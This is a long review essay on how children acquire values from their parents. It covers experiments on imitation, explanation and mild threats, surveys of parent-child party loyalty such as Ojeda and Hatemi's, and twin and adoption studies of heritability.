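Children often learn more from watching an act than how to perform it. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) showed three-year-olds an adult doing something new and arbitrary with some objects, just once. The adult gave no sign that this was the right way to do it. When a puppet then used the objects differently, children objected and corrected it. They had inferred from one person's action that everyone should do the same.

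Strictly speaking, nothing the children saw supported that conclusion. A norm covers more than the single act a child sees. It applies to other people and other days, and it classes some things that nobody has yet done as mistakes. The child has to supply all of that and decide how far the norm extends, since the same act fits many norms. A girl who watches an adult donate half of his gift certificates could conclude that people should give half, that they should give something, that they should help the poor, or that this is how the bowling game works. All four conclusions would lead her to put certificates in the box, so the donation experiments mostly can't distinguish them, though only a girl who drew the third would be likely to behave differently towards a hungry classmate.

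Small cues affect whether children treat an adult's behaviour as a rule. Preschoolers who watch an adult open a puzzle box tend to copy even plainly unnecessary steps. Blake and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied more faithfully after hearing "Everyone does it like this" than after hearing "I am going to make a necklace". They also suggest that Indian children may treat whatever a parent does as the way things are done, while American children may see it as one option among several. Children of the Aka, the foragers whose infants received so much brief teaching, copied very little in a similar study, while children of their farming neighbours copied a lot. So the habit of finding rules in other people's behaviour varies between societies, and children may partly learn it.

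Children's readiness to infer norms helps explain how they could acquire many rules without lessons, but it explains less about how they acquire good ones. Schmidt's three-year-olds defended an arbitrary way of handling objects, and a child with the same tendency could just as easily infer that girls serve the food or that nobody plays with the new boy. Children also need some way to tell which patterns matter, such as noticing who gets hurt.

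### Explanation and command

An adult can help with that by pointing out the harm. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman called this "induction", and contrasted it with power assertion and with the withdrawal of love, such as refusing to speak to a child who has misbehaved. Suppose a boy pushes his sister over, and his mother tells him, "She's crying because you hurt her." In Hoffman's account, the mother's displeasure makes him stop and listen. Her words draw his attention to his sister's distress, which he partly shares, and to his having caused it. Together, these make him feel guilty.

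Hoffman thought the amount of pressure mattered, because the boy ignores his mother if there is too little, and if there is too much he becomes frightened or angry and thinks about himself instead of his sister. Hoffman also proposed that children remember the content of such explanations better than when or where they heard them. Years later, the boy knows that pushing hurts people but has forgotten who told him, so the idea feels like his own. This would explain the sense of having generated a value oneself, which Grusec and Goodnow list among the things that promote acceptance.

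Evidence from families generally supports Hoffman, but it is not strong. In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that American seventh graders whose mothers used more induction tended to show more guilt and other signs of an internal conscience, while those whose mothers used more power assertion tended to show fewer. The pattern held mainly for middle-class children and their mothers, and was weak or absent for working-class children and for fathers. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (1979) had only a small group of mothers record incidents at home with their toddlers. They found that children whose mothers explained the harm with feeling were more likely to comfort victims and make amends, while calm explanations seemed to have little effect.

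The temperaments of parents and children could explain these correlations, as in the studies of caregivers' reactions at home. Mothers who explain a lot may also differ from other mothers in warmth, patience and free time.

Experiments avoid these problems, though they usually test explanations given in advance rather than discipline after a misdeed. In Eisenberg and Geisheker's *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, third and fourth graders heard an adult talk about sharing. The adult appealed to empathy, appealed to norms or stayed neutral, and was sometimes a powerful figure, such as the children's own principal. The appeal to empathy increased anonymous giving whether or not the speaker was powerful. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues report that most experiments on such appeals have found a positive effect, although results on talk about donating in general are more mixed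 than those on setting an example. Bryan's exhortations, for instance, had no effect.

Ross Parke's experiments in the late 1960s and 1970s came closer to discipline. He punished boys with a noise for touching attractive toys, then left them alone with the toys. When he gave no reason, a loud noise worked better than a softer one, and a noise before the boy touched the toy worked better than one after. When Parke also explained why the boys shouldn't touch the toys, for example because they might break, the boys obeyed more, and the loudness and timing mattered less. Giving a reason can evidently partly substitute for punishment, and AI researchers have since made a related comparison by training models on reasons as well as examples. But "it might break" is about the toy, so Parke's result supports explanation in general more than it supports Hoffman's emphasis on the victim.

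### The forbidden robot

In 1965 Jonathan Freedman compared a mild threat with a severe one. He showed schoolboys several toys, the best by far being a battery-powered robot, and told them not to play with the robot because it was wrong. He also told some of them that if they did, he would be very angry and would have to do something about it. Then he left the room. Nearly all the boys in both groups obeyed.

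Several weeks later, a different adult brought the boys back for what seemed to be an unrelated test and let them play with anything in the room, including the robot. The boys given the severe threat were more than twice as likely to play with it as those given the mild one. With other boys, Freedman had stayed in the room after making the threat, and for them its severity made little difference later. The effect of the mild threat seems to have lasted only when a boy had resisted temptation by himself.

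Freedman explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct doesn't fit their beliefs. A boy who leaves an appealing robot alone out of fear can explain his restraint by the fear, but one who does so after a mild request needs another reason, so he may conclude that he didn't want to play with it or that playing with it really is wrong. The finding resembles the one about toddlers who helped less after receiving toy cubes. In both, a strong outside incentive produced the behaviour at the time but made it less likely to last once the incentive was gone.

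Only one of the two conclusions a boy might draw is moral, however. In an earlier experiment by Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith, preschoolers who had obeyed a mild threat came to like the forbidden toy less, but losing interest in a toy is not the same as acquiring a value. Mark Lepper (1973) provides better evidence that children acquire values this way, because children who had resisted a toy under a mild threat were later less likely to cheat at a different game.

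Researchers replicated the immediate effect several times in the 1960s and 1970s, generally with small samples. There is much less evidence for the delayed effect, which matters more for upbringing. The forbidden toy experiment has not had a large joint replication like the one that failed to reproduce the result of the hill experiment with babies. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) did run one for the theory behind it, cognitive dissonance. They had nearly 5,000 adults in 39 laboratories write essays, in most cases against their own views. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more than people who feel obliged to write, but they did not. Freedman's finding is therefore unexplained, though not refuted, and it would be unwise to rely on it much until someone repeats the experiment with several hundred children.

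### How far the results reach

A child in these experiments typically gives up a few sweets or certificates that she won minutes earlier. White (1967), in *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, found that when the stakes were reasonably high, just watching an adult give did not make children significantly more charitable. If that is right, the bowling experiments overstate what example alone can do where it matters most, since most moral demands require giving up more than a gift certificate. But they may also understate the effect of example, because a parent can set one thousands of times, and an effect too small to detect after one demonstration could still be large after ten years.

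Using strangers probably also affects the results. Bryan and Midlarsky (1967), in *Training Charity in Children*, gave 160 girls in the first four grades one of ten kinds of training. The girls gave up sweets for charity more often when they had a warm relationship with the experimenter and she also said how pleased she was by such sacrifices. Neither the warmth nor the expressions of pleasure worked alone. A parent usually has a warm relationship with the child already, so a remark that has no effect from a stranger might have one at home. This may partly explain why talk looks weak in Bryan's experiment and stronger in the survey.

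Children may also be guessing what the experimenter wants. When an adult bowls, wins and conspicuously donates next to a box that the child will soon have to herself, the child can easily infer that she is expected to donate too. Testing her in private removes the fear of being caught, but she may still do what she thinks is expected. Freedman dealt with this better than most by having a different adult run the later session for an apparently different purpose.

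Most of the experiments measured what children did within minutes. White tested the children again after several days, and Freedman waited some weeks, which is unusually long. Trials of school programmes run for longer, but like families, they combine example, talk and explanation rather than testing each separately.

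## Family surveys: how far children's values match their parents'

Parents hope to influence their children for much longer than an experiment lasts. To measure how closely children's values end up matching their parents', researchers usually ask both the same questions and correlate the answers. A correlation of 0 means the parent's answer doesn't help predict the child's, and 1 means it predicts the child's perfectly.

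Political scientists have compared the party loyalties of parents and children for more than fifty years. The correlations in American families range from about 0.3 to 0.6, and most researchers took them as evidence that parents pass their party on. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, objected that two people can give the same answer without one having got it from the other. They also looked at which party the child believed the parent supported. This let them separately measure the two steps that Grusec and Goodnow described, perception and acceptance. Ojeda and Hatemi call the second step "adoption".

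Supporting a party differs from holding a moral value, but people can name their party in a word. That makes it much easier to check whether a child knows which party their mother supports than whether the child knows how much she values honesty.

### What children know about their parents' party

Ojeda and Hatemi used data from two surveys. The Health and Lifestyles Study covered 8,636 American families in 1988 and included questions about both parents. The National Longitudinal Study of Youth covered 3,356 families and included questions only about mothers, with the political questions asked in 2006 and 2008. According to the American Sociological Association's *More Than Half of ‘Children’ Misperceive or Reject Parents’ Political Party Affiliations* (2015), the "children" were aged 16 to 82 in the 1988 survey and 18 to 37 in the later one, and most were adults.

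The researchers sorted everyone into Republicans, Democrats and people in between. They then counted how many children knew which group their parent was in, and how many were in the group they thought their parent was in.

| | Mothers, 1988 | Fathers, 1988 | Mothers, 2006–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the parent, and agreed | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Right about the parent, and disagreed | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
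| Wrong about the parent, and agreed with what they believed | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Wrong about the parent, and disagreed with what they believed | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |

More than half of the children therefore misperceived or rejected their parent's party. In 1988 the figure was 53.5 per cent for mothers and 54.2 per cent for fathers, and in the later survey it was 51.2 per cent for mothers.

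That makes the children sound more rebellious than they were. About seven in ten were right about their parent's party, and at least two-thirds of those shared it, so fewer than half did both. The definition of agreement is also strict. A Republican's daughter who says her vote varies counts as having rejected her mother's party, and 36 per cent of the children in 1988 said their vote varied.

### Matches by mistake

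A simple comparison of parents and children can mislead. Suppose there are only two parties, and the invented figures are the same as for the father who hates waste. Seventy per cent of children perceive their mother's party correctly, and 70 per cent adopt the party they perceive, whether or not they are right. As before, 49 per cent match their mother because they knew her party and adopted it.

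Another 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) match her because they mistake her party and then reject the one they think she supports. A boy might think his Republican mother is a Democrat, decide to be different from her and become a Republican. A researcher who asked only for the mother's party and the child's would find that 58 per cent match and overstate transmission by 9 points. In general, if a share *p* of children perceive correctly and a share *q* adopt what they perceive, the observed match is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), but only *pq* of it could be transmission.

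The mismatches are misleading too, because not every child who differs from her parents is showing moral autonomy. In this example, 42 per cent of children differ from their mother. Half of them knew her party and rejected it, but the other half meant to follow her and got her party wrong.

The real figures are close to these invented ones. When the answers include a middle category, a child who is wrong about her mother's view, and disagrees with the view she thinks her mother holds, may still not match her mother's actual view. The visible match for mothers in 1988 was therefore somewhere between 46.5 and 58.2 per cent.

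### Belief and loyalty

Children's beliefs about their parents' party predicted the children's own party far better than the parents' actual party did. Ojeda and Hatemi calculated how much more likely a child was to lean Democratic when the belief or the actual party moved one standard deviation (a typical amount) toward the Democrats. For mothers in 1988, the chance rose by 15 percentage points with the child's belief and by 1 point with the mother's actual party. In the later survey, the figures were 23 and 4.

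Ojeda and Hatemi infer that a parent's party influences a child almost entirely through what the child thinks that party is. The correlations roughly fit this explanation. In 1988, the mother's party correlated at 0.70 with the child's belief about it, and that belief correlated at 0.51 with the child's own party. If the mother's party influenced the child's only through that belief, the two should correlate at about 0.70 × 0.51, or 0.36. The actual correlation was 0.39.

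But the link between belief and loyalty could run the other way. A woman who became a Democrat at college may assume that her mother is one too. In the table, she would appear as a case of transmission if she is right, and as someone who adopted a mistaken belief if she is wrong. Stattin's finding that parents and adolescents project their own values onto each other suggests that this happens a good deal. Each survey recorded the child's belief and party at roughly the same age, so we can't tell from either survey which came first.

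The table may also miss some of the parents' influence. A father might teach his daughter to side with the underdog and never mention how he votes. If she becomes a Democrat because of this and wrongly thinks he is a Republican, she counts as a child who misperceived and rejected his party, although she got her politics from him. The 46 to 49 per cent is therefore best read as the proportion of children who know their parent's party and have the same one. The proportion whose party comes from their parents could be higher or lower.

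### Talk and support

Political talk at home helped children to perceive their parents' party, but Ojeda and Hatemi found no sign that it made children adopt that party. In the later survey, people said how often they had heard the adults at home talk about politics when they were growing up. About 22 per cent said never and 48 per cent said once in a while. The more talk they remembered, the more closely their belief about their mother's party matched what she said herself. Parents and children who talked more were more alike overall, because more of the children knew which party their parents supported.

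Support from parents showed the opposite pattern. The 1988 survey asked how much people's parents listened to their worries, understood how they felt and could be counted on to lend them a few hundred dollars. People who reported more support were no better at naming their parents' party, but they were more likely to share the party they thought their parents had. A child who has misunderstood her parents could therefore be more likely to end up disagreeing with them if they are supportive.

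The result for talk is only weak evidence about explanation, though, because the survey question was about overhearing adults. A child can hear her parents complain about the governor every evening without anyone giving her a reason to agree. Neither survey measured both talk and support, so we don't know what happens when a supportive parent also explains.

The result for support also partly conflicts with what Knafo and Schwartz found among Israeli adolescents, who perceived their parents' values more accurately when they saw the parents as warm and responsive. Perhaps warmth helps children learn values, which a parent has to convey in many small ways, but makes little difference to learning a party label, which a child can pick up from one remark. Both teams found that children perceive their parents' views more accurately when the parents agree with each other. In the 1988 survey, the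 correlation between the mother's party and the child's belief about it was 0.76 when the parents shared a party and 0.47 when they didn't.

*The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (Hatemi and Ojeda, 2020) extended the work to three studies with 4,852 parent-child pairs. It again found that children adopted their parents' party less than half the time. They were more likely to adopt it when they were close to their parents and when their parents' values were strong. More educated children were more likely to reject it.

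The journal printed the wrong table for the perception step, and Hatemi and Ojeda (2022) published the correct one in an erratum under the same title. The corrected table confirms that children from more political homes perceived their parents' party more accurately in both studies that measured this. Closeness and the strength of the parents' values made no reliable difference to perception in any study. More educated children perceived their mothers' party more accurately in the National Longitudinal Study of Youth, although the paper's abstract says that education does not affect perception. The other two studies found no such effect.

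Other work on political families lends more support to parental influence. ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation* describes an analysis by Clinton Jenkins, who used a study that began in 1965 with more than 1,600 American high-school seniors and their parents and later added the seniors' own children. Parents with consistently liberal or consistently conservative views were significantly more likely to pass their attitudes on. The corrected table gives little support, at least for party, to the idea that this is just because such parents' views are easier for children to recognise. *Listen to Me*, based on 1,048 pairs of American parents and middle-school children, describes political transmission as "alive and well" and argues that it depends on how well parents and children communicate. This fits Ojeda and Hatemi's finding of more resemblance where parents and children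 talked more.

### Religion, prejudice and parenting

Parents try harder to pass on some things than others. Pew Research Center found that American parents were twice as likely to think it highly important to pass on their religion as their politics. They considered both much less important than raising children who are honest, ethical and hard-working. So the surveys of party loyalty may be measuring something many parents care little about passing on.

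Most parents pass their religious affiliation on to their children, and most pass on their political affiliation too, according to a review by Pew's Alan Cooperman reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *When It Comes to Religion and Politics, Parents Are More Influential Than They Think*. This needn't contradict Ojeda and Hatemi, because a count of matching labels includes children who match their parents by mistake, and the rate depends on how researchers classify people in the middle.

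The influence of religious parents may also last. Silverstein, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Religious Life Course in an American Baby-Boom Cohort*, followed 385 people who were 16 to 26 in 1971 into midlife and old age. They conclude that parents who were more intensely religious in 1971 strengthened their children's religiosity. Religion should be easy for a child to see, because a family that goes to church every Sunday takes the child along. Religious parents also choose many of the people their child meets, so the child hears the same message from a priest, a youth group and her friends' mothers.

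Non-religious parents also pass on their lack of religion, often without trying. In Pew's survey, only 8 per cent of religiously unaffiliated parents thought it very or extremely important that their children share their religious beliefs, compared with 70 per cent of white evangelical parents. Yet the University of Münster's *Families play a key role in passing on religion* (2025) reports that passing on non-religion is now the norm in eastern Germany and becoming more common in other Western societies. A child who never goes to church has no religious practice to reject, and in eastern Germany she will probably meet few people who go.

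Parents and children can share a label and still disagree a good deal. The German science news service idw reports of the same research that religion never passes down in exactly the same form. A woman may call herself a Catholic because her mother did, yet think her mother quite wrong about divorce. *Intergenerational Transmission of Values* criticises researchers on similar grounds for often judging transmission solely by how alike parent and child are.

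Attitudes to other social groups are closer to moral values than party or church membership is. *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?* (Degner and Dalege, 2013) combined 131 studies of these attitudes, covering more than 45,000 parent-child pairs. The average correlation was medium-sized, which by convention means about 0.3. A correlation of that size would leave roughly nine-tenths of the variation in children's attitudes unrelated to differences in their parents' attitudes.

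The correlation between parents' and children's attitudes depended partly on how researchers measured it. It varied with whether parents or their children reported the parents' attitudes, how similar the questions for parents and children were, and whether people answered in private. It also varied with the child's age, but that was because the overlap between children's and parents' questions differed by age, so the variation isn't evidence about how children develop.

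People evidently don't repeat their own upbringing in any simple way when they become parents, even though children see more of how their parents raise them than of almost anything else adults do. *Intergenerational stability in parenting across two generations* (Kerr and Branje, 2025) combined studies that had followed families over three generations. Across 408 estimates from 24 sets of data, the average correlation between how parents were raised and how they raised their own children was only 0.12. The two generations of parents raised children decades apart, however, and the younger had married into families with habits of their own.

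### Families playing for money

People may describe themselves as more generous than they are, so economists have also watched families make choices with money. Cipriani, Giuliano and Jeanne (2013), in *Like Mother Like Son?*, had Hispanic and African American families play a public goods game. Each player can keep her money or put some into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among everyone. If the experimenter doubles the pot for a group of four, each dollar a player puts in earns the group two dollars but returns only fifty cents to her. Her contribution is therefore a rough measure of how willing she is to cooperate. The researchers found no significant correlation between children's contributions and their parents'.

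Chowdhury, Sutter and Zimmermann (2022) found much more resemblance between parents and children in 542 families in rural Bangladesh. They measured people's patience, their willingness to take risks, and how they treated others when dividing money. On all three, children resembled both their mothers and their fathers, even after the researchers accounted for personality and the family's socioeconomic status. The researchers could also sort whole families into two types, one relatively patient, risk-tolerant and generous, the other relatively impatient, cautious and spiteful.

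The difference may come from the games. How much a child contributes to a common pot depends on her values and on what she expects the other players to do, so a generous girl who expects to be cheated may keep her money. This makes the game a noisy measure of generosity, and noise weakens the observed correlation. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't noise. If the true correlation between parents' and children's generosity were 0.5 and each measure had a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation would be about 0.2, which is easy to miss in a small sample.

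Where families live may also matter. In the experiment by Blake and colleagues, a parent's generous example increased children's giving in Indian villages but not in Boston, and *Learned Generosity?* found no correlation between how much American parents and their young children shared. There are too few studies to conclude that families in South Asia pass on generosity and American families don't, but the American results count against the idea that children everywhere simply take on their parents' level of generosity.

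### What a correlation leaves open

Parents and children can be alike even if the parents taught the children nothing. Imagine two towns of the same size. In one, 80 per cent of adults and 80 per cent of children are Republicans and the rest are Democrats. In the other, the percentages are reversed. Suppose children ignore their parents and follow the town. In the Republican town, 64 per cent of parent-child pairs will both be Republicans and 4 per cent will both be Democrats, so 68 per cent will match. The total is the same in the Democratic town. Across the two towns, the correlation between parents and children is 0.36, almost as high as the 0.37 to 0.39 that Ojeda and Hatemi found in 1988. Few American towns are that lopsided, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it could well be part of it.

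Researchers can partly control for a shared culture by comparing real parent-child pairs with pairs made up of parents and other people's children. Omnicuris, a website for health professionals, summarises a study that did this with 1,055 Chinese parent-child pairs. The real pairs held more similar values than the unrelated pairs, so living in the same society doesn't account for all the resemblance. The summary attributes the rest to socialisation in the family, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because a real parent and child also share a neighbourhood, an income and genes, and they influence each other.

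Children can also change their parents' minds. A girl who gives up meat may persuade her father to eat less of it, and a survey a year later would find that the two agree. Miklikowska (2016), in *Like parent, like child?*, pointed out that research on prejudice had neglected this possibility, and surveyed 507 adolescents and their parents twice, two years apart. Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show whose attitudes changed first. But they aren't conclusive, because something outside the family, such as refugees arriving in town, may affect a teenager sooner than her parents. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* therefore treats resemblance as the product of a network of influences among parents, children and their shared surroundings.

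Correlations can also understate parents' influence, because they measure only differences between families. Suppose every parent in a country teaches that it is wrong to torture a cat, and every child learns it from them. A survey would find no correlation, because the parents' answers don't differ. Many of the values parents most want to pass on, such as honesty, may be of this kind, because nearly all parents share them.

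## Twin and adoption studies: why children resemble their parents

Family surveys can't show whether children resemble their parents because of their upbringing or their genes, since most parents provide both. Researchers have tried to separate the two by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer genes, and by studying adoptive families, in which parents and children share a home but not genes.

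### How the twin design works

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have the same genes. Fraternal twins, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twin pairs of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, their genes may be the reason. *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour* (Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues, 2023) calls this comparison the classical twin design.

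It splits the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability, A, is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, C, is whatever else makes twins in one family alike, and the non-shared environment, E, is whatever makes them differ. Identical (monozygotic, or MZ) twins have all of A and C in common, so their answers should correlate at A + C. Fraternal (dizygotic, or DZ) twins have only half of A in common, so theirs should correlate at A/2 + C. Solving for the three shares gives

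A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose researchers ask twins how important it is to help other people, and the answers correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins. Fraternal twins share only about half the genes that vary between people, so heritability is twice the gap of 0.21, or 0.42. The shared environment accounts for 0.45 − 0.42, or 0.03, of the variation, and the non-shared environment accounts for the remaining 0.55.

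A heritability of 0.42 means 42 per cent of the variation between these people is associated with differences in their genes. It does not mean that 42 per cent of a child's kindness is genetic, or that there is a gene for helping. Genes might make a child quick to feel upset when someone cries, and years of ordinary experience could turn that into a concern for others. The 0.03 means growing up in the same home made the twins hardly more alike than their genes alone would have, though the home may still have affected each of them. The 0.55 covers everything that made identical twins give different answers, including a teacher only one of them had and a question one of them misread.

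These formulas depend on assumptions that may be false. Critics point out that identical twins may be treated more alike and spend more time together than fraternal twins, which would make them more similar for non-genetic reasons. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested whether such purely environmental explanations could account for twins' political similarity and found little support for them.

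Twin studies also assume that couples pair up at random, which leads to an error in the opposite direction. People tend to marry someone with similar politics and religion. If those views are partly genetic, the fraternal twins of such couples share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas mistakenly count the extra similarity as an effect of the home.

The formulas can also give impossible answers. In a German study of children, the importance of achievement correlated at 0.47 for identical twins and 0.03 for fraternal twins of the same sex. That gives a heritability of 0.88 and a shared environment effect of −0.41, which is impossible because a share of variance can't be negative. Chance may partly explain this, or genes may have effects only in certain combinations, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins rarely do. Researchers now usually fit statistical models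 that allow for these possibilities, and the model for achievement put heritability at 47 per cent.

### Children's values in Germany and Israel

In that German study, *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (2016), Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath sent questionnaires to the families of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11. The children and their parents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be in charge or someone who wants to help those around them, and rated how much they resembled each one. The answers gave scores for eight values.

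Including the parents allows a direct test of parental influence. A child gets half of her genes from each parent, so if genes alone explained the resemblance, parent and child should correlate at roughly half the heritability. Across the eight values, heritability averaged 26 per cent, which predicts a correlation of about 0.13. The actual parent-child correlations averaged about 0.12, leaving almost no resemblance for upbringing to explain.

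| Source of differences between children | Average share | After correcting for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 26% | 37% |
| Parents' influence apart from genes | 1% | 1% |
| Overlap between parents' genes and the home they provide | 1% | 2% |
| Other surroundings that twins share | 7% | 10% |
| Surroundings that twins don't share | 65% | 50% |

Kandler and colleagues report no evidence that parents make their children's values resemble their own except through genes. Security was a partial exception. The best model for it included no genetic influence, and parents' influence was small but statistically reliable, accounting for 4 per cent of the differences in this value. The signs of parental influence on benevolence, power and self-direction were weaker. The researchers suggest that friends may explain some of the similarity between twins that does not come from their parents.

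Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied even younger children, 174 pairs of seven-year-old Jewish twins in Israel. Children this age might struggle with a questionnaire, so an experimenter tested each twin separately, using 20 cartoon stickers with captions such as "to help others" and "to be rich and powerful". The child sorted the stickers by importance, and the researchers combined the answers into four groups of values.

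| Group of values | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genes | Shared environment | Upper limit for shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | 0.45 | 0.28 | 47% | None | 43% |
| Concern for others | 0.31 | 0.15 | 29% | None | 29% |
| Tradition, security and conformity | 0.37 | 0.15 | 31% | None | 32% |
| Openness to change | 0.19 | 0.20 | None | 19% | 33% |

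Only openness to change, which covers independence, excitement and enjoyment, showed an effect of the shared environment. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that adults control most of what seven-year-olds do, so children have little chance to act on a natural taste for independence until they are older. In the German sample, where most participants were older, genes did matter for openness to change.

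An influence marked "none" in the table may still exist. The researchers dropped an influence from the model if the fit did not get noticeably worse, and what it had explained was then attributed to the remaining influences. For power and achievement, the full model attributed 33 per cent of the differences to genes and 11 per cent to the shared environment. The last column shows the upper end of the 95 per cent range in the full model. With only 62 identical pairs, the study could have missed a substantial family influence on any of these values. By the same standard, genes could account for up to 40 per cent of the differences in openness.

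One result suggests that the study missed an effect of the shared environment. Children from religious families ranked tradition, security and conformity higher than children from non-religious families did (3.35 against 3.13 on a five-point scale). Twins always share their family's religion, so if growing up religious caused that difference, the true effect of the shared environment can't have been zero. Uzefovsky and colleagues think religion probably shapes these values, since seven-year-olds don't choose how religious their family is. But parents who are cautious by temperament may be drawn to religion and also pass on that temperament genetically, which could explain the difference too.

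Larger and older samples show a broadly similar pattern. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam's review of all published twin studies of values, reports that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies. Where heritability was statistically significant, it ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, and the width of this range is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure. The shared environment generally had a weaker effect, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

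### Moral principles and authoritarian attitudes

A ranking of success, safety and kindness doesn't tell us what someone thinks is right when those values conflict. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study by Timothy Bates of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. The twins answered questions about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Heritability was 58 per cent for the belief that we should help everyone impartially, and 42 per cent for the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. The two attitudes were associated with largely different genes. There was very little sign that growing up in the same household made twins more alike in either attitude.

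Earlier studies of moral judgement disagree. Zakharin and Bates (2022) combined two twin studies with 2,020 participants and found that two broad sets of moral concerns were heritable, one about harm and fairness to individuals and the other about holding a group together. But *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* reports that the only direct test published before it found little genetic influence on judgements about such concerns. So the heritability of moral judgement is less well established than Zakharin and Bates's figures might suggest.

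Parents do seem to pass on authoritarian attitudes by means other than genes. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, used data from 1,440 German twin families, with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Each person responded to four statements about authoritarianism, such as "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue", and four about social dominance, a preference for some groups to stand above others. The data also included 435 other siblings and about 2,000 parents, so the researchers could separate what parents do to all their children from what happens only to twins.

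Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism in ways other than through genes, but there was no reliable sign that they did the same for social dominance. After correction for measurement error, a further 17 per cent of the differences in authoritarianism came from an overlap between genes and upbringing. A couple who value obedience may pass on genes that incline their daughter towards it and also run a strict home, so both influences push her the same way. Crediting that 17 per cent to genes alone or to parenting alone would be arbitrary.

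Kandler and colleagues think the difference arises because obedience and convention affect how a family lives together, whereas attitudes to rival groups mostly come up outside the home. Religious practice may also convey authoritarian values at home. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and eight short statements are a crude measure of two complicated attitudes.

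Twins also shared an influence on authoritarianism that their other siblings did not. It was negligible at 15 but clear at 21 and 27, perhaps because twins have friends in common and talk to each other about politics once they can vote. Each age group came from different families, so we can't be sure that anyone's attitudes changed. But the result counts against the idea that only genes and separate experiences matter by adulthood.

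### When children leave home

Families seem to influence young people's political attitudes more than the twin studies of values would suggest, at least in adolescence. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (2009), by Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, found that family and other shared surroundings were important in adolescence, when genes had very little influence. After the age of 21, genes had a substantial influence. Hufer and colleagues later found a similar but less pronounced increase in genetic influence on whether young Germans placed themselves on the left or the right.

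People have the same genes after they leave home, but more freedom to follow their inclinations. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* explains that adolescents mostly live with their parents and share the household's expectations, while young adults can seek out surroundings that suit them. A 17-year-old who likes novelty may still go to church and repeat her father's opinions at dinner. At 23 she can move to a city and choose friends who also like novelty, and they may change her politics. In a twin study, this would count as a growing influence of genes, even though her friends caused much of the change.

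If this explanation is right, parents can have a real influence that doesn't last. But it doesn't fit every attitude. Kandler and colleagues predicted that the genetic share of authoritarianism and social dominance would rise with age, and found no reliable increase in either. Religious values also remain strongly connected with the family. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study by Button and colleagues in which the heritability of religious values rose from 29 per cent in adolescence to 41 per cent in young adulthood, but the contribution of the shared environment fell only from 44 to 37 per cent.

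### Adoptive families

Adoption provides a more direct test. If an adopted girl resembles the parents who raised her, genes she shares with them can't be the reason. Suppose parents' and children's attitudes correlate at 0.35 in biological families and 0.15 in adoptive ones. The home then accounts for 0.15 and genes for the remaining 0.20. This calculation goes wrong if an agency places the children of religious mothers with religious couples, because adoptive parents and children may resemble each other partly for genetic reasons.

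Researchers may not be able to separate the effects of genes and culture by studying families that stay together, even if they include many kinds of relatives. The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* discusses a model in which parents pass on both genes and culture. If children take up culture from each parent in the same proportion as genes, both produce the same pattern of family resemblance, and researchers can distinguish them only by studying families separated by adoption or fostering.

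In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families with children over 30 to find out whether parents' influence lasts beyond adolescence. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, both parents influenced their children through genes and in other ways. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while the home that parents provided had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism.

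This is the best evidence here against the claim that parents' influence disappears once children leave home. The participants had been adults for more than a decade and could have dropped their parents' views by then, and an egalitarian attitude is close to a moral value. The result need not contradict what Kandler and colleagues found among German children. Parents who care about equality may argue for it for years, but few of them try to persuade their children that adventure, one of the eight values in the German questionnaire, is or isn't important. Adults can also report their attitudes more reliably than seven-year-olds, which makes a modest family influence easier to detect.

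Parents also influence what their children do in politics. *It Runs in the Family* followed Swedish adoptees to see who stood for election. People whose parents had been candidates were 5 percentage points more likely to stand; normally, only 2.27 per cent of people did. Factors after birth, such as upbringing, mattered as much as factors before it. But a parent on the local council can give an adopted child useful contacts as well as a sense of public duty, and the comparison counts both as the influence of the home.

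### Do parents matter?

Parents can affect their children's values in ways that don't make siblings more alike, so a shared-environment estimate close to zero doesn't mean that parents have no effect. The twin results do weaken the case for parental influence that rests on family resemblance, because in several of these studies genes could account for most or all of that resemblance.

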